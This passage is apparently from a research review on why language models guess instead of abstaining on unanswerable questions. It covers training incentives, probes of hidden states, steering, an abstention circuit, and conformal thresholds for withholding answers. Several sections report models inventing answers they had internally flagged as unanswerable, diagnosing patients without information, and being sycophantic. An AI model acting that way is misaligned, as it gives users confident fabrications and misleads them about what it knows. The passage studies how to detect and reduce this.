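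Shi and colleagues also report that the increased abstention carried over from mathematics to general questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, compared with 9% with standard RLVR. However, all their answerable test questions were in mathematics, so a model that had learned to answer "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would get the same score.

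### A theorem about systems that always answer

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) proves that some systems must make errors unless they can abstain, whatever their training. The theorem is about consistent reasoning, which means answering a problem correctly whatever its wording.

In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver a₁ and a₂ per second, and the task is to minimize the total treatment time. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the best plan is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds. The question can give each rate in many forms, including a small computer program that calculates the number to any precision.

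If each problem has only one permitted wording, some program can answer all of them correctly. But a program that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. Roughly, the difficulty arises when the two rates in a problem look equal. The program can check only finitely many digits before it answers, so someone who has its code can write two rates that agree on those digits and then differ in whichever direction makes its answer wrong.

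A program that can give up avoids these errors. Bastounis and colleagues show that a program with a time limit can either return a correct answer with a valid explanation or say "I don't know". Given enough time, it solves every problem in the collection that has a single solution. No program can determine in advance which problems those are, so it has to try every problem and stop when the time runs out.

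The theorem assumes an idealized computer that accepts questions of any length. It guarantees that the system fails on some question slightly longer than its own program, although Bastounis and colleagues expect shorter ones to exist. The theorem covers problems whose answers follow from the text of the question, unlike the problems that matter most here. No such theorem is needed to show that a model can't answer the question about the flight, because nothing in the question's text determines the answer.

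Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, connects the theorem to how developers train models. If reinforcement learning rewards only correct final answers, abstaining earns no reward, and the model learns to answer every kind of question. Part of the evidence comes from *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), in which Chenlong Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with no tools involved, made models more likely to call tools they didn't have. Ravikumar argues that the training teaches a general policy of always producing an answer, and proposes the remedy from the theorem, which is to give models a way to say "I don't know".

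Ravikumar puts strict limits on this connection. The paper doesn't apply the theorem directly to language models, because it doesn't claim that current models reason consistently in the required sense, and reinforcement learning doesn't generally make them do so. It also doesn't treat a practical method, such as abstaining below a confidence threshold, as equivalent to the mathematical function in the theorem. The findings share only a system's inability to abstain when it should. Ravikumar would give up even this reading if a method without abstention fixed all the failures. So the theorem is weak evidence about why actual models guess, and the training experiments are much better.

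### What incentives leave unexplained

Accuracy scores do not fully explain why models guess, because some models often decline to answer. The SimpleQA results that Ravikumar lists for eight models from 2024 vary widely. GPT-4o mini declined 0.9% of the questions, got 8.6% right and got 90.5% wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku declined 75.3%, got 5.1% right and got 19.6% wrong. Their developers faced the same leaderboards, so other training choices must matter a great deal. Ravikumar accepts that developers have improved abstention by training models for honesty, without any change to the main benchmarks.

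Models also guess too much when they are told the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues repeated their SimpleQA experiment with the scoring rule written into each question. When an error lost one point, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 per 100 questions and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, even without the fix, so models do respond to incentives. But when an error lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the fix, which is worse than if they had abstained every time. Training on accuracy may have caused this overconfidence, but putting a better scoring rule in the prompt doesn't eliminate it.

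The incentive argument fits many questions about live information, the future and professional matters, because a guess about the temperature, an election or a diagnosis has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues point out that access to search doesn't change this, since guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search fails to settle the question. Medical exams may make the habit worse because they nearly always supply enough information to choose an option. This could be why models in AbstentionBench diagnosed patients they had been told nothing about. The incentive argument doesn't explain why a model would name a dose for the dog whose weight is missing. If no dose counts as correct, a guess and an abstention both score 0, so the model has probably carried the habit over from other questions.

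The theory of pretraining errors fits live information less well, because it treats each response as permanently valid or wrong, while "It is 3 °C in Oslo" is true only on some days. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out errors that depend on context outside the prompt. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier version of the theory, in which a fact is anything the source documents can contain. By that definition, a model that repeated last winter's temperature from its training text would be stating a fact, and one that read today's temperature off a sensor might be hallucinating.

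Models probably also answer these questions because their training text contains few examples of people declining to answer for lack of access to the information. People who write about the weather have usually seen it, and people who can't answer a question online mostly don't reply. The smallest model in the hallucination tax study provides some evidence that the number of examples matters. When 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, it received the same reward for abstaining as the other models but hardly learned to abstain. With 30%, its average abstention rate on the unanswerable tests rose to about 90%. The study can't fully separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more reward, because each added unanswerable problem was both another example and another chance to earn a reward.

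The evidence that users' preferences are to blame is weaker. Someone who asks for a diagnosis may well rate a confident one above an honest "I can't tell", and preference training would then teach models to guess confidently. Shi and colleagues suggest that preference data may contain too few refusals or fail to reward them. But their training used an automatic check and no human preferences, so preference data can't explain the drop they measured. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* states that training on human feedback makes models sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users. A sycophantic model might agree with a user's guess about a diagnosis, but that is different from offering its own guess. Moreover, preference training raised abstention recall in Tülu 3.

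## Do models detect internally that a question has no answer?

Models often detect internally that a question has no answer. A simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity can usually distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones, even when the model then invents an answer. But the highest scores come from test questions whose wording reveals that they are unanswerable, and the signal is much weaker on questions from ordinary users.

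### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a hidden state, a vector of usually thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from these vectors.

To build a probe for unanswerability, researchers run the model on some hundreds of labeled questions and record the hidden state h at one layer and one token, often the last token before the response. They then fit a weight to each number in h, usually by logistic regression:

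P(unanswerable | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The language model itself doesn't change.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a random unanswerable question higher than a random answerable one. Suppose two unanswerable questions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two answerable ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC measures only the ranking, a probe with a high AUROC can still misclassify many questions if the threshold for calling a question unanswerable is in the wrong place.

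A high AUROC also doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the response changes.

Early evidence of both kinds came from Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They gave three models passages and questions from three datasets, and trained each probe on 800 examples. With a plain prompt, the models mostly answered even when a question was unanswerable, and their F1 for identifying unanswerable questions ranged from 6% to 46%. The probes, which read the last layer at the first token of the response, scored 76% to 90%. Probes on the first layer, which represents words without their context, scored at most 48%.

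Mentioning in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable brought out much of this hidden ability, raising the models' own F1 to between 54% and 92%. When the researchers erased the part of one model's hidden state that predicted answerability, its F1 fell from 50% to 31%, so the model had been making some use of it.

### Confidence in an answer is a different signal

A model also produces a more familiar signal, the probability it gives to its own answer. Wagner compared the two signals on the same questions in five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5). Each model was given up to 300 SelfAware questions, which fell into three groups, answered correctly, answered wrongly and unanswerable. Wagner measured output confidence by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and by the model's uncertainty about the first token. The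 table shows the AUROC of equally simple classifiers trained on each signal.

| Signal | Correct or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The averages for Gemma 2 2B show why confidence does so badly in the last column. In standardized units, its confidence was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions, so low confidence can't distinguish wrong answers from unanswerable questions. The hidden-state score was 0.90 for correct answers, 0.86 for wrong answers and −0.90 for unanswerable questions, so it separates unanswerable questions from the rest but barely separates correct answers from wrong ones. Wagner therefore proposes a separate threshold for each signal.

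The training labels might have caused this pattern, because correctly and wrongly answered questions were both labeled answerable. Wagner tested this by training the probe without the wrongly answered questions. The probe still separated those questions from the unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

### How much of the signal is wording

A classifier that looks only at which words a question contains, without a language model, reaches 0.87 on SelfAware. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, so a probe can score well by recognizing their style.

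CREPE is a fairer test because its questions with and without false premises differ much less in wording. Real users wrote both kinds in the same Reddit forum, where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of CREPE's questions rest on a false premise, and Wagner took 500 of each kind.

| Method | AUROC on SelfAware | AUROC on CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, no language model | 0.87 | 0.59 |
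| Output confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model if it can answer correctly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

The probe still comes out ahead on CREPE, but its score of about 0.7 is far below 0.99. The loss of clues in the wording probably explains only part of the gap. A model has to know the relevant fact to notice a false premise, whereas it can recognize a philosophical question without specific knowledge. Part of the signal seems to be general, because a probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, almost as well as one trained on CREPE itself.

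Even a signal this weak has some use. Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering, and it objected to 74% of the questions with false premises but also to 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspicious, the model objected to 42% of the questions with false premises and 14% of the sound ones. Half the questions in this experiment had false premises, so using the probe raised the share of objections that were to such questions from 56% to 75%. At CREPE's natural rate of one false premise in four questions, the share with the probe would be only about 50%.

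### Steering a model toward abstention

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) used an even simpler probe. They averaged a model's hidden states over unanswerable questions and subtracted the average over answerable ones. The difference is a direction, and the further a question's hidden state lies along it, the more likely the question is to be unanswerable. In Wagner's test on CREPE, such directions scored 0.74 to 0.78, slightly better than logistic regression.

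Researchers can also use a direction to steer a model, by adding a multiple of it to the hidden state while the model runs. Lavi and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B this way on four reading datasets. Adding the direction at full strength made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions and 95% of answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced abstention to 19% and 2%, respectively. The direction therefore affects behavior, but strong steering mostly changes how readily the model abstains, not how well it tells unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

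All those questions came with a passage. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu instead used math and code prompts that break a formal rule, such as computing the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. They tested eleven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. A single direction in a model's activations separated the impossible prompts from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.94. Difficulty doesn't explain this, because the same method barely separated hard problems from easy ones (0.61). The signal was also present in models that had only been pretrained, so instruction tuning didn't create it.

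Du and Hu then asked why models still answer impossible questions despite having such a clear signal. Earlier work had traced chat models' learned refusals of harmful requests to a direction in their activations. If models used the same mechanism for impossible questions, this direction should line up with the one that signals an impossible question. The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.087, so training a model to refuse harmful requests probably doesn't teach it to decline impossible questions.

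The separation is less clean than that number suggests, because Du and Hu measured it after removing the main sources of variation among answerable prompts, such as topic and format. Without that step, the average cosine was 0.24, and in one case it was 0.78.

Of the four models tested, steering along the impossibility direction worked best in Mistral-7B, where it changed the model's behavior 33 to 44 percentage points more often than a random direction did. On reading questions whose passages contained the answer, steering toward abstention had an effect of only 4 to 24 points. The main claim covers only questions that break a formal rule, which excludes nearly every question about live information or the future.

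### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that decide between answering and abstaining. Just before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. The researchers listed the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for a question x is:

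Δ(x) = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

A positive margin means the model leans toward answering. Across ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. The tests used Known-Unknown Questions, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, whose questions require several passages. On average the margin was lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. The models also leaned toward abstaining on about 32% of the answerable questions.

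The circuit analysis examines where this preference comes from. A model's final hidden state is a sum of contributions from its attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. The margin can therefore be split into one contribution per component. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each component's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first with added pressure to open every gate and then with pressure to close every gate. A component promotes answering if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, and it promotes abstention if its gate stays closed despite the pressure to open.

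In the median model, only about 5% of components passed either test. Components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention in later layers. The researchers conclude that a model builds up a bias toward answering and then corrects it too late and too weakly.

Their interventions only partly support this account. Doubling or tripling the output of the abstention components cut wrongly attempted questions from 30% to 20% but raised wrongly declined ones from 32% to 42%, much as steering would. Removing the components that supposedly promote answering made models answer more. Far more decisions flipped from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the other way (3.4%), and the margin became worse at separating the two kinds of question. "Promotes answering" is therefore too simple a label for these components, which also help the model tell which questions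 it can answer.

A small neural network that read only the circuit's components made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and it cut wrongly declined questions from 32% to 13%. A network that read the same number of randomly chosen components got 69%, so the circuit's components are more informative than random ones. HaMI, an existing detector that reads whole hidden states, averaged 79%, so most of the gain comes from training a classifier on internal activity and only a little from knowing the circuit.

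Nguyen and colleagues describe these errors as a failure of control rather than knowledge, which is probably true of many of them. But the best classifier was wrong on 19% of questions, so the signal may be missing or ambiguous for some questions.

### Reasoning models that notice the flaw

The same gap appears in models' written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models on 1,000 unanswerable mathematics problems from the dataset of the hallucination tax study. Although prompted to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, the models did so only 18% to 52% of the time. They made up an answer on 17% to 29% of the problems. On the rest, they kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, often after identifying the flaw in the problem.

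The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at intervals and asked for an immediate answer. Models said "I don't know" at least once on 53% to 85% of the problems where they had run out of tokens, and on 19% to 47% of those where they had made up an answer. These percentages are somewhat inflated because a model had many chances to abstain on each problem.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to explain why each problem was unanswerable, and at least 81% of the explanations were correct. This is weaker evidence because the request reveals that there is a flaw to find. Their probe, which doesn't have that problem, classified the questions more accurately as the reasoning went on, reaching more than 80% accuracy in most models by the end.

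Their remedy uses a probe to check the model's hidden states after each segment of reasoning. Once the probe's estimate that the problem is unanswerable passes a threshold, the system inserts an instruction and ends the reasoning. The instruction warns that information may be missing, forbids assumptions and tells the model to output "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything undefined. The table shows the results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems.

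| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems | With the remedy | Solved answerable problems | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

On UMWP, the set of simpler word problems, abstention rose by 7 to 30 percentage points. Both the probe and the instruction matter. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained on 74% of the unanswerable problems when the probe triggered the instruction, but on 42% when an interim "I don't know" from the model triggered it. When the system ended the reasoning without the instruction, the same model made up answers more often than it did with no intervention (35% compared with 25%).

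### Live data, the future and professional judgment

None of these experiments asked a model for live information both with and without access to it. The best available evidence is how well a probe trained on one kind of unanswerable question works on another. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) measured this in six current open-weight models.

| Training and test questions | AUROC |
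|---|---|
| Two sets of flawed mathematics problems, each tested on the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| Two sets of passages that may lack the answer, each tested on the other | 0.77–0.90 |
| Trained on SelfAware, tested on flawed mathematics problems | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes transfer well between datasets whose questions are missing the same thing, but a probe trained on SelfAware does no better than chance on mathematics. Models might represent known unknowns separately, or the probe might have mostly learned a style of question. A classifier that uses only word counts scores 0.94 on Kamiński and colleagues' SelfAware sample. When they removed the part of the hidden state that word counts can predict, the probe's score on mathematics rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They therefore do not choose between the two explanations.

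Thresholds carry over even less well than rankings. In two of the models, a probe trained on other kinds of question flagged at least 94% of mathematics problems as unanswerable, whether or not they were, and flagged no SQuAD questions. When four models used such a probe to decide whether to abstain, they responded correctly 52% to 61% of the time. A one-line instruction to abstain did better, at 58% to 66%.

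The results on passages are the most relevant to live information. A model that has to give the temperature in Oslo without a sensor feed is much like one whose passage lacks the answer, and its hidden state may well reflect that. An outdated reading is harder to recognize, because this morning's temperature looks like an answer until the model compares the time of the reading with the current time. None of these probes was tested on outdated readings.

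The closest experiment, *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026), uses 1,404 pairs of test items made from videos of simulated physics scenes. In half of the pairs, the question stays the same, but in one version a wall hides the outcome or the video stops too early. In the other half, the video stays the same, but one version asks a question that can't be answered from it. Probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B distinguished the two versions with an AUROC of up to 0.91, even on types of scene they hadn't been trained on. However, the probes may partly have detected the wall or the early ending rather than the lack of evidence.

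The typical model in this test noticed a flaw in the wording of a question about four times as readily as it noticed missing visual evidence. Good results on flawed mathematics problems may therefore overstate how well models would notice a missing sensor feed. Prompting models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient helped a lot, raising GPT-5 Pro's abstention rate from 18% to 64%.

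Known-Unknown Questions includes many questions about the future, and probes do well on it, but so do word counts, again at 0.94. Words such as "will" often indicate that nobody has the answer yet. This clue fails for events around a model's knowledge cutoff. A question about who won an election last month is in the past tense, yet a model without tools can't answer it if its training ended before the election. To recognize that it can't answer, the model would have to compare the date of the event with its own cutoff, and a high score on Known-Unknown Questions doesn't show that it can do this.

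The evidence is thinnest for questions that require professional judgment. A patient's details often emerge over several messages, and Kamiński and colleagues found that in 74% to 98% of such conversations, probes trained on single questions indicated one or two turns too early that the user had supplied enough information. A medical assistant that relied on such a probe would stop asking questions too soon. Some cases also read as complete even though nobody has examined the patient. The probes in these studies were trained on questions with a gap or flaw in the text, so there is little reason to expect them to flag a case that lacks only an examination.

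## How can a system decide when to withhold an answer?

A system can withhold an answer when some measure of its confidence falls below a threshold. Researchers call this selective prediction. The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be. Measuring confidence is harder, because the usual signals indicate whether an answer is likely to be right but often fail to show that a question can't be answered at all.

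### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which gives the rule:

answer only if p > L / (1 + L)

When the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer (L = 1), the threshold for answering is a 50% chance of being correct. It rises to 75% for L = 3, 90% for L = 9 and 99% for L = 99. Someone choosing a coat could use a temperature that has a 60% chance of being right, but someone deciding whether a road has iced over needs one that is much more likely to be right. If abstaining also carries a penalty d, for instance because the user then has to look elsewhere, the threshold falls to (L − d)/(1 + L).

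The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. In Chow's version, the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, so the system rejects when the chance of error exceeds c. (Setting c to 1/(1 + L) gives the rule above.) The system only needs to know whether p is above 1 − c, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where p values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

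Abstaining has diminishing returns. Suppose a system abstains whenever the chance of error is above 20%. The next questions it could decline have about a 20% chance of error, so declining 100 of them avoids about 20 errors and loses about 80 correct answers. Chow proved more generally that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold, a result that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates.

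All of this assumes that the probabilities are accurate, but those from language models commonly contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input.

### Coverage and selective risk

The effect of a threshold can be measured by coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers.

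Suppose a system answers ten questions with confidences of 98, 95, 92, 88, 80, 70, 62, 55, 35 and 20%. Its answers at 70, 35 and 20% are wrong, and the other seven are right. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering step by step traces the curve of risk against coverage.

| Answer if confidence is above | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Score if L = 1 | Score if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
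| 90% | 30% | 0 | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 75% | 50% | 0 | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 65% | 60% | 1 | 17% | 4 | 2 |
| 60% | 70% | 1 | 14% | 5 | 3 |
| 50% | 80% | 1 | 13% | 6 | 4 |
| 30% | 90% | 2 | 22% | 5 | 1 |
| 0% | 100% | 3 | 30% | 4 | −2 |

The best score comes at a threshold of 50% when L is 1 and 75% when L is 3, as the rule predicts. With only ten questions, this agreement is partly luck. Risk also doesn't rise steadily with coverage. It falls from 17% to 13% when the system answers two more questions correctly and still has only one wrong answer.

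*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the minimum share of questions on which a system must abstain to reach a target selective risk, even with a perfect confidence signal. If the system would get a share μ of all questions wrong and the target is α, the minimum is (μ − α)/(1 − α). In the example, μ is 30%, so reaching a risk of 10% requires abstaining on at least 22% of the questions, or three of the ten. This system would have to abstain on five because its wrong answer at 70% confidence ranks above two right ones.

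A system may have to abstain on most questions to keep its error rate low. Kotte tested open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, without giving them any documents. The models got 80% wrong on average. A model with that error rate would have to abstain on at least 78% of the questions for no more than 10% of its answers to be wrong.

### Four ways to measure confidence

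The cheapest signal is the probability the model gives to its own answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. It needs no extra computation, but some commercial models don't reveal these probabilities. It also penalizes length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 4-token answer has a probability of 0.66 and a 20-token answer only 0.12. The usual correction averages over the N tokens, as in perplexity:

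perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token))

This gives 1.11 for both answers, but it still mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. If a model is equally likely to write "Paris" or "It's Paris", each gets a lower probability, although both are right. Confidence scores can also be very inaccurate. In Kotte's tests, average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while error rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

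Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer a question, then showed them the question and answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to (A) is called P(True), and measuring it requires one more short query. P(True) tended to stay near 50% with no worked examples in the prompt, but was reasonably well calibrated with 20. Showing the model several of its own sampled answers also helped on short-answer tasks. The main weakness is that a model has more trouble judging its own mistakes than other people's, since it only writes answers to which it assigns high probability.

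Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before answering. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were right as the training target. On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated the ones the model could answer from the ones it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. On tasks outside its training data, the AUROC ranged from 0.61 for completing a passage to 0.93 for arithmetic. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a source that addressed the question, although training had used only bare questions. A signal for live information would similarly have to rise when a sensor feed is connected.

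A system can also sample several answers and check whether they agree. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, took Gemini Pro's most likely answer, sampled ten more, and asked the model how many of the ten matched it. Counting matches worked about as well as using answer probability for short trivia answers, and better for long answers. The method needs about ten times as much computation per question, plus the computation for the comparisons.

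Semantic entropy is a more refined measure of agreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps. They sample ten answers, use a language model to group those that imply each other, and then add up the probabilities within each group c to calculate:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × log P(c)

When a model's probabilities aren't available, P(c) can be the share of sampled answers that fall in group c. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, even if their wording differs. Groups of six, three and one give about 0.90 (using natural logarithms), and ten answers with different meanings give 2.30.

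In tests on five question sets and six models from 2023, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. P(True) and entropy over exact wordings both scored about 0.70. Semantic entropy can make mistakes when grouping answers by meaning. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the response.

Neither agreement nor semantic entropy can detect an error that the model makes every time, as Farquhar and colleagues state. They also used a version of SQuAD without the unanswerable questions. Consistent errors limit both methods for questions about live information. A model with no sensor feed might give a different temperature for Oslo in every sample, which would reveal that it is guessing, but it might also give the December average ten times. Similarly, a model whose training ended before an election might name the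 same former officeholder in every sample.

### Conformal abstention

None of these signals comes with a threshold that keeps errors to a known rate. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a score can rank errors well without guaranteeing anything about the error rate of the answers that pass. Conformal abstention uses labeled data to choose a threshold that does provide such a guarantee.

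In Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' version, the developer runs the system on n questions whose answers are known. For each possible threshold λ, W(λ) is the share of these questions that the system would answer wrongly instead of declining. The developer then picks the lowest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × W(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration questions and a target α of 5%, this allows at most four wrong answers. The extra 1/(n + 1) accounts for the possibility that the system also gets the next question wrong. The probability that the system answers a new question wrongly is then at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets and new questions. This guarantee holds for any model and any confidence signal, though the system will abstain more if the signal is poor.

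The guarantee limits how often the system answers wrongly across all questions, whereas selective risk is the error rate among only the questions it answers. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong meets a 5% target, even though its selective risk is 50%. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that selective risk is more useful to users because they can see whether they got an answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' method can't be applied directly to selective risk, because it requires a quantity that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, and the ten-question example shows that selective risk can rise.

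Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, describe an alternative that controls selective risk directly. It counts the errors among the calibration questions the system answered and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. To certify a risk of 10% with 90% confidence, a system needs at least 22 answered questions with no errors, or 38 with one. (If the true error rate were 10%, a run of 22 right answers would happen less than 10% of the time.)

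Both guarantees assume that the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no special order. When Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and used it on another where the model's error rate was above the target, the system missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusted the threshold after each result did no better. Some researchers don't claim a conformal guarantee. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), for example, tunes its thresholds on held-out data without one.

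Salem and colleagues found that the standard method exceeded its risk budget in up to 47% of trials when the proportions of different groups of questions shifted moderately. Certifying a separate threshold for each group fixed this on a set of school science questions, but it reduced the share of questions that the two main models answered by 22 to 37 percentage points.

The guarantee also depends on how the developer decides whether an answer is wrong. For a dataset with long answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 automatic verdicts by hand. A standard measure of word overlap got 45 of them wrong, while a language model with a tuned threshold got 4 wrong.

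For unanswerable questions, the most serious problem is that the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose 5% of users' questions are unanswerable and the target error rate is also 5%. A system could invent an answer to every unanswerable question and still meet the target, provided it made no other errors. If the calibration set is a trivia quiz in which every question has an answer, the guarantee doesn't cover unanswerable questions.

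### Separate budgets for two kinds of error

A confident model may answer a question with a false premise as fluently as a sound one. Wagner's experiments on SelfAware showed that answer confidence poorly predicts whether a question is answerable, and that a probe for answerability poorly predicts whether an answer is correct. A system that uses only confidence therefore needs a very strict threshold to block unanswerable questions, and that threshold also blocks many correct answers.

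Wagner's policy uses both signals, each with its own threshold, and answers only if both are high enough. Its two error budgets allow the system to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable questions that it would get wrong. Wagner chose the thresholds on one set of questions, then used another set to calculate upper limits for both error rates that hold together with 90% confidence. On Llama-3.1-8B, four policies met both budgets. The table shows how many of the model's 16 right answers in the final test each policy allowed.

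| Policy | Right answers given | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on answer confidence only | 5 of 16 | 0.31 |
| Threshold on the probe only | 7 of 16 | 0.44 |
| Thresholds on both | 12 of 16 | 0.75 |
| One learned score that combines both signals | 13 of 16 | 0.81 |

Using both signals clearly helps, but two thresholds did no better than a single score that combines the signals. Two thresholds do let a developer adjust and report the two error rates separately. The error budgets sometimes matter more than the method. A 50% limit on wrong answers is very loose, yet Wagner couldn't certify a tighter one on any model. The two-threshold policy met both budgets on only two of the five models. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 random splits of the data, it produced a certificate 68 times.

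SelfAware is also an easy test, since wording alone reveals most of its unanswerable questions. On CREPE, which uses questions from real users, four of the five models had a probe threshold certified to keep them from answering more than 15% of the questions with false premises. But the probe's signal was so weak that, with this threshold, those models answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions.

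Pointing out a false premise would often be more helpful than abstaining. Instructing Llama-3.1-8B to do this made it object to 57% of sound questions. Wagner then used the probe to decide when to give the instruction, and the model objected to 14% of sound questions and 42% of false premises. When Wagner gave the instruction to the same number of questions at random, those figures were 20% and 26%, so the improvement didn't come just from giving it less often. Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results.

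A model can be right to object to a question but get the details wrong. With the instruction always on, an automatic check against human-written corrections confirmed a correct objection for only 47% of the false premises with Llama and 61% with Qwen. The check probably missed some good corrections that were worded differently, but some of the other unconfirmed objections were made up.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

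A simpler method is to tell the model the threshold and let it decide. Frontier models still guessed too much when Kalai and colleagues tried this. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether smaller open models follow such a rule, using 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. The prompt told each model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a stated threshold. In some tests, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain".

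For comparison, Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. A program converted the model's P(True) for its answer into a calibrated probability and withheld the answer if that probability was below the threshold. The table gives average abstention rates on 500 short factual questions.

| Threshold | Rule in the prompt | Rule plus the "I abstain" line | Threshold applied outside the model |
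|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 93% | 54% |
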